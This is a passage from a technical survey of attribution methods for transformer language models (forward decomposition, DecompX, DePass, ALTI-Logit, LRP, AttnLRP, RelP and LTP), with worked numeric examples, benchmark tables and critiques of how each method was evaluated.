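3. Normalize the new shares in the same way and multiply them by $W_{\text{in}}$. Each neuron's input $z$ is now a sum of token shares $z_k$ and a bias share.
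4. Divide each neuron's output among those shares, multiply by $W_{\text{out}}$, and add the results to the residual stream.

The bias vector $b_i$ goes through the same steps and accumulates each layer's biases. Every step preserves the total, so the shares still add up to the model's own vector after the last layer. After a final normalization, the dot product of each share with $u_w$ is that token's contribution to the logit.

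The recursion can also start at a later layer with other pieces, such as the outputs of that layer's heads. Each piece's score then includes its effect through later layers, which direct logit attribution leaves out.

An ordinary forward pass stores $N \times d$ numbers per layer for a prompt of $N$ tokens. The recursion stores $N \times N \times d$, about half of which are zero because of the causal mask. With 1,000 tokens, a width of 4,096 and 16-bit numbers, the full array takes 8.2 gigabytes per layer instead of 8.2 megabytes. At 4,000 tokens it takes 131 gigabytes. The matrix multiplications also grow by a factor of about $N/2$, even if the code skips the zero shares. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) lists the extra computation as a limitation. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls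 the overhead minimal because the shares can be processed in parallel, but this reduces only the running time, not the arithmetic or the memory.

If we want to explain only one logit, a backward pass through the frozen network gives the same token scores with much less computation, as long as step 4 is linear in the shares. The forward version is useful when we want more than one number per token, because it gives each token's contribution to every logit, at every position and layer, and to any direction inside the network.

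### Passing an activation function

Consider one neuron with activation function $g$ and input $z = \sum_k z_k + b$, where $b$ includes the bias share from earlier layers. For a gated neuron, let $z$ be the gate's input and $v = \sum_k v_k + c$ the value of the other branch, so that the output is $g(z)\,v$. Three rules divide the output:

| Rule | Token $k$ receives | The bias term receives |
|---|---|---|
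| Tangent | $g'(z)\,z_k$ | $g'(z)\,b + g(z) - g'(z)\,z$ |
| Ratio | $\dfrac{g(z)}{z}\,z_k$ | $\dfrac{g(z)}{z}\,b$ |
| Frozen gate | $g(z)\,v_k$ | $g(z)\,c$ |

All three are exact, in the sense that the token shares and the bias share add up to the neuron's output.

Oh and Schuler replace the activation function with its tangent line at the neuron's actual input and assign the line's intercept to the bias term. They describe the decomposition as exact for any activation function that is differentiable almost everywhere. It is exact only because the intercept is defined as whatever the slope term leaves over, so any other slope, such as 7, would also give an exact sum with a different remainder.

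The remainder depends on the prompt, so the bias term contains more than fixed parameters. For example, GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17 at an input of about −0.75. The slope there is zero, so every token gets a share of zero and the whole output goes to the bias term, even though the tokens determined the neuron's input.

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) replaces the activation function $g$ with a line through the origin whose slope is the ratio of the function's output to its input. For GELU this ratio is $\Phi(z)$, the same factor that the detached Jacobian holds constant. The rule needs a function with $g(0) = 0$. A sigmoid, for example, returns about 0.5 for an input of 0.01, so the ratio would be about 50 and tiny shares would become large ones.

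Suppose a GELU neuron with no bias receives 3 from token A and −2 from token B. Its total input is 1 and its output is 0.841.

| | Token A | Token B | Bias term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | 3.250 | −2.167 | −0.242 | 0.841 |
| Ratio | 2.524 | −1.683 | 0 | 0.841 |
| Removal effect | 0.887 | −2.155 | – | −1.268 |

Both rules give token A about three times its removal effect.

For ReLU the tangent and the ratio coincide, since the slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones and the intercept is always zero. This makes it easier to see where the error comes from:

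| Shares of A and B | Output | Contributions | Removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | 1 | 3 and −2 | 1 and −2 |
| 2 and −3 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and −2 |

In the upper row, removing A changes the output by only 1, because a ReLU's output cannot fall below zero. In the lower row, the neuron is off, so both tokens get a share of zero, even though B is what keeps it off and removing B would raise the output to 2. Any rule that multiplies a token's share by the neuron's current slope or ratio misses the effect of tokens that keep neurons off.

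Freezing the gate removes a different kind of influence. Suppose that in a gated neuron with a ReLU gate, token A adds 2 to the gate and 1 to the value path, while token B adds 0 to the gate and 2 to the value path. The output is then $2 \cdot 3 = 6$.

| | Token A | Token B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the gate | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Freeze the value path | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Removal effect | 6 | 4 | 10 |

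Multiplying out $(2 + 0)(1 + 2)$ gives 2 from A alone and a joint term of 4 from A's gate share times B's value share. Freezing the gate assigns the joint term to B, while freezing the value path assigns it to A. Removing either token eliminates the joint term, so the two removal effects count it twice and sum to 10 instead of 6.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) freezes the gate and the RMSNorm scale to carry each attention head's output through the next MLP layer of Llama-style models. According to the paper, the heads' results add up only approximately to the MLP output, because freezing the gate is a first-order approximation. Even with an exact rule, they would not add up to the full output, because the MLP's input also includes the residual vector from before the attention layer, which has its own share of the output.

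### Where the biases go

Oh and Schuler keep the bias term separate all the way to the logits. This adds one vector per position, and the token scores then sum to the logit minus the bias score. Making the token scores sum to the full logit requires distributing the bias score among the tokens.

Modarressi and colleagues do this at every bias in the network. A bias vector $b$ goes to the tokens with weights

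$$\omega_k = \frac{|b \cdot x_k|}{\sum_{k'} |b \cdot x_{k'}|},$$

where $x_k$ is token $k$'s share at that point. Long shares that line up with the bias receive most of it. For example, let $b = (1, 0)$, and let the shares be $(3, 0)$ and $(-1, 5)$. The weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The absolute value means that the second token receives a quarter of the bias even though its own share points the other way. Modarressi and colleagues chose this formula because it did well in preliminary tests, and they note that other formulas may work too.

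A third option is to drop the biases. Chen and colleagues do this in Unpack, reasoning that constants carry no information about the input. However, a bias's contribution to the logit varies from prompt to prompt.

### Stopping at the MLP layers

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, a method that avoids the activation function. It first divides each attention layer's direct contribution to the logit among source positions, with the attention weights and normalization scales frozen. It then estimates what fraction of the vector at each source position came from each token, and divides that position's contribution among the tokens in those proportions. Suppose two positions contribute 10 and 4 to a logit, and the token "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first and a quarter of the vector at the second.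 Then "upon" receives $10 \cdot \tfrac12 + 4 \cdot \tfrac14 = 6$.

The fractions come from one mixing matrix per layer, with rows that sum to one, and the method multiplies these matrices across layers. Arras and colleagues explain that, leaving biases aside, the logit is the sum of the token scores and a separate score for each MLP layer's output at the last position. The method does not redistribute an MLP's score to the tokens that activated it.

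This can leave out a lot. Ferrando and colleagues found single MLP neurons that help with grammar. One of them promotes singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that", as in "William described this movie". ALTI-Logit attributes the effect to the MLP layer and none of it to "this".

A fraction also loses information that a vector keeps. Suppose token A contributes $(1, 0)$ to the vector at a position and token B contributes $(0, 1)$. A head reads only the first coordinate and adds 10 to the logit. ALTI-Logit gives each token 5 because they make up equal parts of the vector, whereas the recursion gives all 10 to A.

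Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on indirect object identification and on sentence pairs in which an earlier word determines the grammatical continuation, as "report" requires "has" rather than "have". They attributed the difference between the two continuations' logits to the input tokens and checked how high the deciding word ranked. Across GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models, ALTI-Logit ranked it higher than did gradient methods or erasure, which deletes each token in turn and reruns the model. A simpler variant that ignores mixing between positions did about as well, except when the deciding word was far away.

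This result is evidence that ALTI-Logit's scores agree with grammar. It doesn't show whether they predict the effects of removing tokens, because erasure measures those effects directly and was one of the methods ALTI-Logit beat. If a model relied on a grammatically irrelevant word, the test would penalize an explanation for correctly identifying that word. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using the method alongside others as a debugging tool, not as a definitive explanation.

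### Subtracting a share without running the model again

Oh and Schuler use their token shares to measure importance. They subtract token $k$'s vector of logit contributions from the model's logits, apply the softmax again, and record how much the log-probability of the next word falls. For words made of several tokens, they subtract all the tokens' contributions at once. They call this ablating the token's contribution, but it takes only one run of the model, so the attention weights, scales and slopes keep the values they had with the token present.

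Oh and Schuler computed the measure with OPT-125M, a small open language model from Meta, on news and other English text. OPT uses ReLU, so the intercepts were zero and the tangent rule gave the same shares as the ratio rule would have. The measure correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient norms. They take this as a sign that it captures something new, though a poor measure would also correlate weakly with others.

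To find out what kind of word most influences a prediction, they took the highest-scoring context word for each of 162,882 predicted words and fitted a regression to the scores. The best predictors were two measures of how often the context word and the predicted word occur together, as "wedding" and "groom" do. Whether the two words were grammatically linked explained less, and whether they referred to the same person or thing explained very little.

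The scores also identified grammatically linked words with a precision of 56.2 percent, compared with 29.2 percent for random earlier words in the sentence. For personal pronouns, the top-scoring word belonged to an earlier mention of the same person or thing in 26.6 percent of cases, which was worse than the 36.8 percent achieved by picking the most recent word of the same part of speech.

Oh and Schuler conclude that language models rely mainly on words that tend to occur together and on exact repetition. Their experiments support this only for contributions calculated with the attention pattern frozen. For example, the name a pronoun refers to might influence the prediction by changing where later heads attend, which the measure would miss. They did not rerun OPT with the high-scoring words deleted, so the study shows that the shares sum correctly but not that they predict the effect of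 deleting a word.

### Masking the highest-scoring tokens in BERT

DecompX has better evidence of this kind. Modarressi and colleagues used BERT models fine-tuned to classify text, and carried the token shares through the classification head too, so that the shares add up to each class's score. To test the ranking of tokens by share, they replaced the highest-ranked tokens with BERT's mask token, reran the model, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger fall means a better ranking. The table gives the average fall over different numbers of masked tokens for sentiment (SST-2), logical entailment (MNLI), question answering (QNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain).

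| Scores from | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX, biases dropped | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| DecompX, MLP layers left out | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX, classification head left out | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

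Carrying the shares through the MLP layers clearly helped on three datasets but hardly at all on QNLI. Dropping the biases breaks completeness, yet it slightly improved the ranking on three of the four datasets. Modarressi and colleagues keep the biases because the biases fix the zero point, which we need to tell which tokens raised a class's score and which lowered it.

The comparison with gradient methods favors DecompX. DecompX produces signed scores for one class, so masking its top tokens removes those that support the prediction. The gradient methods' scores were vector lengths, which are never negative, so their top tokens include some that oppose the prediction. Without the classification head, DecompX also has to use lengths, and it then does about as well as the gradient methods, but worse on SST-2. Most of its lead therefore seems to come from its signed scores, not from its rule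 for activation functions.

Modarressi and colleagues deliberately masked many tokens together. They point out that deleting either adjective from "The movie was great and amusing" may leave the sentiment unchanged, so removing one token at a time would make both look unimportant. The results therefore support the ranking of tokens under joint masking, but not the size of each score.

### Dividing a neuron's output with a softmax

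DePass follows the same recursion as the other forward methods but has another rule for step 4. Hong and colleagues compute each share's part $z_k$ of the neuron's input and turn these numbers into positive weights:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{m} e^{z_m}}.$$

Token $k$ then receives $\alpha_k\, g(z)$. The weights sum to one, so the rule is exact for any activation function. In the ReLU example with shares of 3 and −2, token A receives 0.993 and B receives 0.007. Their removal effects are 1 and −2, so the result is close for A but far off for B. A token that inhibits a neuron receives a share of the output that is small and has the wrong sign.

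The weights also give credit to tokens that add nothing to a neuron's input, because each still contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the sum. If one token adds 3 and twenty others add 0, the token that activated the neuron gets only about half of the neuron's output. The scores also depend on how we group the tokens. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the two tokens of "Catalonia" score 6.16 and 1.27, for a total of 7.43, but the word scores 6.38 if they treat it as one piece from the start. Under the tangent, ratio and frozen-gate rules, the total and the whole-word score would be equal. And because the weights depend on the shares, a single backward pass can no longer replace the recursion.

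Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a heuristic and justify it by its results. On prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by", they deleted the highest-scoring tokens and gave the rest to Llama-2-7B-chat as a new prompt. Deleting the top 10 percent changed the probability of the right answer by 80.8 percent with the softmax rule and by 59.4 percent with a linear split, which appears to be the ratio rule. Deleting the top 50 percent changed it by 98.2 and 92.4 percent, respectively. The softmax rule also did better when they kept only the top tokens. This may be because it limits how much a token can get when large shares cancel. For example, if two tokens contribute 100 and −99 to a ReLU's input, the ratio rule gives the first token 100, although removing that token changes the output by only 1.

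They also ran these tests against ablation:

- **Tokens.** On Llama-2-13B-chat, deleting the tokens that DePass ranked highest reduced the probability of the answer more than deleting those chosen by attention weights, gradient × input or integrated gradients. When they kept only the top tokens, the methods were about equal, and attention weights did slightly better.
- **Heads and neurons.** On Llama-2-7B-chat, switching off the components with the highest DePass scores lowered accuracy more than following activation size or a gradient estimate did.
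- **Misleading context.** They trained a linear classifier to detect false statements from a model's activations, used DePass to find the tokens responsible for its verdict, and deleted those tokens. A false statement in the prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on factual questions from 60.6 to 3.3 percent, and the deletion brought it back to 59.2. Deleting the tokens on which the classifier itself fired brought it back only to 16.0. But on the multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, this simpler approach worked better for both Qwen2 models.

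Other results show only that the contributions sum to the total. For example, Hong and colleagues divided the activation of a "climate change" feature from a sparse autoencoder among the tokens of a prompt. The feature's activation on the word "change" was 15.7. The earlier word "climate" contributed 16.5, and other words reduced the total. This is plausible, but they did not delete "climate" to see whether the feature would stop activating.

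### A less favourable test of DePass

A later comparison found DePass much weaker. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against their own method, which runs a decomposition backward and divides credit between the gate and the value path. They set token embeddings to zero instead of deleting tokens. The table gives, in percentage points, the probability of the correct answer when only the top-ranked tokens remain, minus the probability when only those are zeroed, averaged over different numbers of tokens.

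| Scores from | Short factual prompts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |

DePass did worse than plain attention weights on all three datasets, and worse than a random order on film reviews. Jantsch and colleagues' own method scored highest on each dataset, an outcome they had an interest in. Zero vectors are also unusual inputs that may disturb the model in ways that deletion does not. The length of the reviews could matter too, since the softmax rule gives some credit to every token that adds nothing. But spreading credit across these tokens would move the result closer to that of a random order, so it would not explain why DePass did worse than random.

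## Rules that share credit between multiplied factors

The detach rules give all the credit for a product to one factor. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) allows other divisions. It works backward from the logit, using a rule at each operation to divide the outputs' credit among the inputs. We can choose a different rule for each kind of operation.

### LRP as an edited gradient

Suppose an operation turns inputs $x_i$ into outputs $y_j$, and let $J_{ji}$ be the derivative of $y_j$ with respect to $x_i$. The basic rule is

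$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{J_{ji}\,x_i}{y_j}\,R(y_j),$$

where $R$ is the credit, or relevance, of a number. Now write each relevance as the number itself times a coefficient, so that $R(y_j) = y_j\,\rho(y_j)$. The $y_j$ cancels, which leaves

$$\rho(x_i) = \sum_j J_{ji}\,\rho(y_j).$$

This is the chain rule, so the coefficients are derivatives of the logit and the relevances are gradient × input scores. An LRP method differs from gradient × input only where it replaces $J$ with something else. Treating the normalization scale as constant is one such replacement, which is why Ali and colleagues could implement their rules with detach calls.

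Software that applies the first formula directly divides by $y_j$, so it usually adds a small constant to the divisor in case $y_j$ is close to zero. This constant absorbs a negligible amount of relevance.

### Half the credit for each factor

In the gated neuron from the previous section, token A adds 2 to the gate and 1 to the value path, token B adds 0 and 2, and the neuron outputs $2 \cdot 3 = 6$. The derivative of the output is 3 with respect to the gate and 2 with respect to the value path. Gradient × input therefore gives A a score of $3 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 1 = 8$ and B a score of $3 \cdot 0 + 2 \cdot 2 = 4$. These sum to 12, twice the output. The half rule halves both derivatives, so A gets 4 and B gets 2.

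The half rule's scores, 4 for A and 2 for B, are the average of the scores from the two detach rules. Freezing the gate gives A 2 and B 4, while freezing the value path gives A 6 and B 0. The half rule's scores are also the tokens' Shapley values, because the rule splits the joint term of 4 equally between A and B.

Halving does not bring the scores closer to the removal effects, which are 6 for A and 4 for B. The ordinary gradient matches B's effect exactly and overstates A's by 2. For a single product, the gradient's error for a token is that token's gate share times its value share. This error is usually small when many tokens contribute, so the half rule then gives each token roughly half of its removal effect.

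Halving every score leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged when there is only one product. In a whole network the ranking can change, because credit that passes through three gated layers is halved three times, to an eighth, while credit that travels along the residual connections is not halved.

The code is short:

```python
def half(y):
    return 0.5 * y + 0.5 * y.detach()

def swiglu(x, W_gate, W_up, W_out):
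    z = x @ W_gate
    gate = z * torch.sigmoid(z).detach()
    return half(gate * (x @ W_up)) @ W_out
```

The function `half` returns its input unchanged but halves the derivative. Detaching only the sigmoid would double the total, and `half` corrects this.

### Rules for a whole transformer

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) divides credit equally between the factors of every product, including the products inside attention. The table lists its rules, where $s_j$ is a match score and $A_j$ is an attention weight.

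| Operation | Rule | Does a constant absorb credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Divide in proportion to each input's term | Yes, if the layer has a bias |
| Activation function | Pass everything to the single input | No |
| Product of $N$ factors | Give each factor $1/N$ | No |
| Division by the normalization scale | Pass everything through, as if the scale were frozen | No |
| Softmax | $R(s_j) = s_j\big(R(A_j) - A_j \sum_k R(A_k)\big)$ | Yes |

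An attention head outputs a sum of weights times values. Each term in the sum gets credit in proportion to its size, and the weight and the value each get half of that credit. The softmax rule carries the weights' half back to the match scores. Each score is the product of a query and a key, and each of these gets half of the score's credit.

In the earlier example, a head has weights 0.9 and 0.1, values 2 and −1, and an output of 1.7. The products of weight and value are 1.8 and −0.1. Half of each product goes to the value and half to the weight, so the values receive 0.9 and −0.05, and so do the weights. The match scores are 2.2 and 0, so the softmax rule gives the first score $2.2 \cdot (0.9 - 0.9 \cdot 0.85) \approx 0.30$ and the second score nothing. The values receive 0.85 in total and the scores 0.30, so the remaining 0.55 of the output is not attributed to any token.

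If both values are 2, the scores rightly get no credit. But the values get only half of the output of 2, and the other half goes to the constant.

The rule also depends on a quantity that has no effect on the model. Adding 5 to both match scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, but in the first example it changes the credit for the two positions' scores from 0.30 and 0 to 0.97 and −0.68, with the total staying the same.

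Achtibat and colleagues defend the constant because a softmax over $N$ positions returns $1/N$ for each of them even when every score is zero, so some of the output does not come from the scores. Forcing all the credit onto the scores would mean dividing by numbers that can be close to zero, and most earlier methods that tried this can become numerically unstable. Achtibat and colleagues regard the credit absorbed by the constant as preserved, because we can think of a bias as one more neuron whose activation is always 1. The attribution scores are complete only when they include that neuron as well as the tokens.

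### How well AttnLRP ranks tokens

Achtibat and colleagues tested the rules by replacing tokens one after another with a baseline value, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order. They then measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. For question answering on SQuAD, they instead checked how often the highest-scoring token was inside the annotated answer. Higher is better in every column.

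| Scores from | Film reviews, Llama 2 7B | Wikipedia, Llama 2 7B | SQuAD, Mixtral 8x7B | SQuAD, Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Attention weights and normalization scale frozen | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

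AttnLRP's lead over the frozen method is small in Flan-T5, which uses standard attention layers, and very large in Mixtral. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the difference to Mixtral's additional operations, which are gated MLPs and a softmax that routes each token to a few of several expert networks.

The SQuAD test assumes that the model relies only on the annotated answer, which Achtibat and colleagues concede is not entirely accurate. Arras and colleagues' comparison of ALTI-Logit with LRP variants has the same limitation. It checks the scores against annotated words in sentences where a verb must agree with its subject, so it measures how well the scores match what a person expects the model to use.

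In a vision transformer, the rule for linear layers mattered far more than the rule for products. An LRP rule that emphasizes positive contributions raised the frozen method's score on ImageNet from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP with the same rule scored 6.19.

AttnLRP also scores neurons. Given "The ice bear lives in the", the small language model Phi-1.5 predicts "Arctic", and one of the highest-scoring neurons activates on text about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched that neuron off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets. The model then placed ice bears in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This confirms that the neurons can steer the output, but it is weak evidence for the scores. The second neuron's output vector promotes words about candy, so amplifying it would probably have this effect whatever its score.

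### The same function written two ways

When a network multiplies several factors in sequence, dividing credit at each product makes the shares depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example $y = x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24. If the network computes $x_2x_3$ first, the half rule gives 12 to $x_1$ and 12 to the product $x_2x_3$, which is then split into 6 for $x_2$ and 6 for $x_3$. If the network computes $x_1x_2$ first, $x_3$ gets 12, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 6 each.

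| How the network computes $y$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| All three at once, $1/N$ each | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Removal effect, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The networks compute the same function and have the same gradients, so the rule violates what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. This principle requires two networks that always give the same output to get the same attributions.

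Nothing about $x_1$ makes it twice as important in one version as in the other, and an engineer might choose between the two orders only because one runs faster. It is therefore hard to defend the difference by saying that an attribution should describe how a particular network computes its output, and so may differ between networks.

Linear attention, a variant without the softmax, can be computed as either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$. You et al. trained a small linear-attention network to recognize handwritten digits and ran it both ways with the same weights. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with the effects of removing single pixels. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the removal effects, so being consistent across versions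 did not make them accurate.

In a standard transformer, the softmax between the two products prevents regrouping. The objection is therefore more a warning about how arbitrary the equal split is than a measurement of error in ordinary language models.

### Comparison with leave-one-out scores

You and colleagues also compared LRP with leave-one-out scores in BERT models fine-tuned to classify film reviews. These scores are removal effects: they masked one token at a time, reran the model and recorded how far the predicted class's logit fell. The table gives the average correlation with these scores and the result of a joint-removal test, which is the difference between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first. SST contains single sentences and IMDB whole reviews.

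| Scores from | SST, correlation | SST, joint removal | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention weights frozen | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, the simpler method of freezing the attention weights matches the removal effects much better than AttnLRP. On IMDB the two methods are practically equal. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. They point out that the rule relies on the slope of the softmax at the observed scores, and a nearly flat attention pattern can have little slope even when removing a token would change the output a lot. However, freezing the attention weights removes both the softmax rule and the equal split between weights and values, so the comparison doesn't show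 how much each contributes.

They then froze the attention weights in some layers and kept AttnLRP's rules in the others. On SST, freezing layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from freezing all twelve. Among single layers, freezing layer 10 helped most, raising the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32. They conclude that freezing helps in the middle and later layers, but on IMDB, freezing layers 11 and 12 lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20. The best IMDB result, 0.30, came from freezing the first seven to nine layers.

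Leave-one-out scores are exact for single tokens, but both LRP methods did better in the joint-removal columns, where many tokens were missing. On IMDB, where the researchers removed tokens in blocks of 16, the LRP methods scored about twice as high as leave-one-out. Leave-one-out ranks redundant words low, such as the two adjectives in "great and amusing". A method that correlates poorly with leave-one-out therefore predicts single removals badly, but it may still find the words that matter together.

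The way the scores were scaled may also have distorted the correlations. You and colleagues scaled each set of scores to sum to one. If they divided by the sum, every sign flipped in any set with a negative sum, which could turn a positive correlation into a negative one. This might affect the results for integrated gradients in particular.

They suggest treating a whole attention block as one operation, so that its internal order no longer matters, but leave this to future work.

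### LRP coefficients in a patching estimate

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation $n$ with $n'$ by multiplying the change by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with the LRP coefficient from the start of this section:

$$(n' - n) \cdot \rho(n).$$

RelP, short for relevance patching, still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. It makes three changes to the derivatives:

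- It treats the normalization scale as constant.
- It treats an activation function as multiplication by a constant, the ratio of output to input.
- It applies the half rule to gated MLPs, which occur in the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models but not in the GPT-2 and Pythia models it was tested on.

RelP keeps the ordinary derivatives of attention, including those of the softmax, so its scores are not complete. They do not need to be, because RelP is meant to predict the result of a patching experiment.

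The test used 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in which the two names trade places. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and measured how much the difference between the two names' logits changed. The table gives the correlation between these measured changes and each method's estimates, with ordinary attribution patching first and RelP second.

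| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Across eight models and three kinds of component, RelP did better than ordinary attribution patching in 23 of 24 comparisons and only slightly worse in the other. The improvement was very large for MLP outputs in GPT-2. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching does particularly badly on the first MLP layer, which works like an extension of the token embedding, so exchanging names changes its input a great deal. The tangent to an activation function often approximates such large changes poorly. For example, the tangent to Swish at an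 input of 1 gives an output of −2.05 at an input of −2. Keeping the ratio of output to input constant gives −1.46, which is also wrong but closer to the true output of −0.24.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied all their rules together, so we do not know which one helped most. It may have been the activation rule, since Baroni and colleagues saw no improvement in attribution patching on this task when they removed LayerNorm, but that evidence is indirect.

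Correlation is also a limited measure of agreement, because it does not change if all estimates are too small by the same factor, and a few large effects can dominate it. The results all come from one task with a simple template, and those for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, are much weaker than the others.

In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to select features of Pythia-70M that make verbs agree with their subjects. Keeping about 100 features and replacing the others with their averages preserved most of the model's performance. Integrated gradients selected sets that were about as good, but required ten gradient steps instead of RelP's one backward pass.

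### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), by Jantsch and colleagues, is the method that outperformed DePass in the previous section. It starts with the answer token's unembedding vector and propagates it backward, giving every position in every layer a target vector $t$ in a single pass. The score of any head, neuron or embedding is the dot product of its output with the target at that point.

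At each layer, five paths add to the target. In the table, a gated neuron has gate input $z$, gate value $g$, value-path input $v$ and output vector $w_{\text{out}}$. For attention,

$$\delta_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(v_j - \bar v_i) \cdot W_O^\top t,$$

where $\bar v_i$ is the average value under the attention weights. This is the derivative of the head's score with respect to the match score $s_{ij}$.

| Path | What it adds to the target | Weight |
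|---|---|---|
| Up (the value path of a gated MLP) | $g\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot t)\,w_{\text{up}}$ | 0.5 |
| Gate | $\frac{g}{z}\,v\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot t)\,w_{\text{gate}}$ | 0.5 |
| Value | $A_{ij}\,W_V^\top W_O^\top t$ | 0.5 |
| Query | $\delta_{ij}\,W_Q^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_h}$ | 0.25 |
| Key | $\delta_{ij}\,W_K^\top q_i/\sqrt{d_h}$ | 0.25 |

The table leaves out the frozen normalization scale and gain, which multiply every path.

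With these weights, LTP's formulas are AttnLRP's rules in a different notation. Both methods give half the credit to each side of a gated product. In attention, they give half to the values, pass the other half through the softmax rule that Jantsch and colleagues adopt from AttnLRP, and then split it equally between queries and keys. In a model without biases, the token scores should therefore be the same. LTP also allows the weights to be changed. Jantsch and colleagues don't include AttnLRP in their benchmark, so their results are best read as a comparison of this family of rules with other approaches.

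The table splits the combined scores from the previous section's benchmark on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into their two parts. "Top zeroed" is the answer's probability after zeroing the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens, so lower is better. "Only top kept" is that probability after zeroing the embeddings of all other tokens instead, so higher is better. Known 1000 is the set of short factual prompts.

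| Scores from | Known 1000: top zeroed | Only top kept | Combined | SQuAD: top zeroed | Only top kept | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 12.58 | 21.27 | 8.69 | 34.07 | 63.22 | 29.15 |
| Last-layer attention | 5.26 | 24.83 | 19.57 | 21.96 | 82.04 | 60.08 |
| Average attention weight | 6.57 | 25.78 | 19.21 | 17.06 | 89.46 | 72.40 |
| DePass | 9.17 | 25.45 | 16.28 | 19.29 | 78.45 | 59.16 |
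| LTP | 5.79 | 33.88 | 28.09 | 17.73 | 92.51 | 74.78 |

LTP has the highest combined score on both datasets, mainly because of the test that keeps only the top tokens. When the top tokens are zeroed, one of the two attention baselines does slightly better than LTP on each dataset. On SQuAD, the average attention weight comes within 2.4 points of LTP's combined score, but on film reviews LTP scores 30.17 and the next-best method 11.89. Jantsch and colleagues report the same ordering for five other models.

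LTP is also fast. Scoring the SQuAD prompts took 129 seconds, compared with about 5,400 seconds for either DePass or activation patching.

Results for heads and neurons were mixed. On Known 1000, LTP's combined score was 123.5, compared with 81.4 for attribution patching and 92.8 for ranking heads by the size of their activations. On indirect object identification, ranking heads by activation size scored 92.9, higher than LTP's 86.9. Scores can exceed 100 because removing components that oppose the answer can leave a partial model that gives the answer more probability than the full model does. The test therefore rewards finding components that support the answer, even if they don't reproduce what the full model does.

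### Better rankings without completeness

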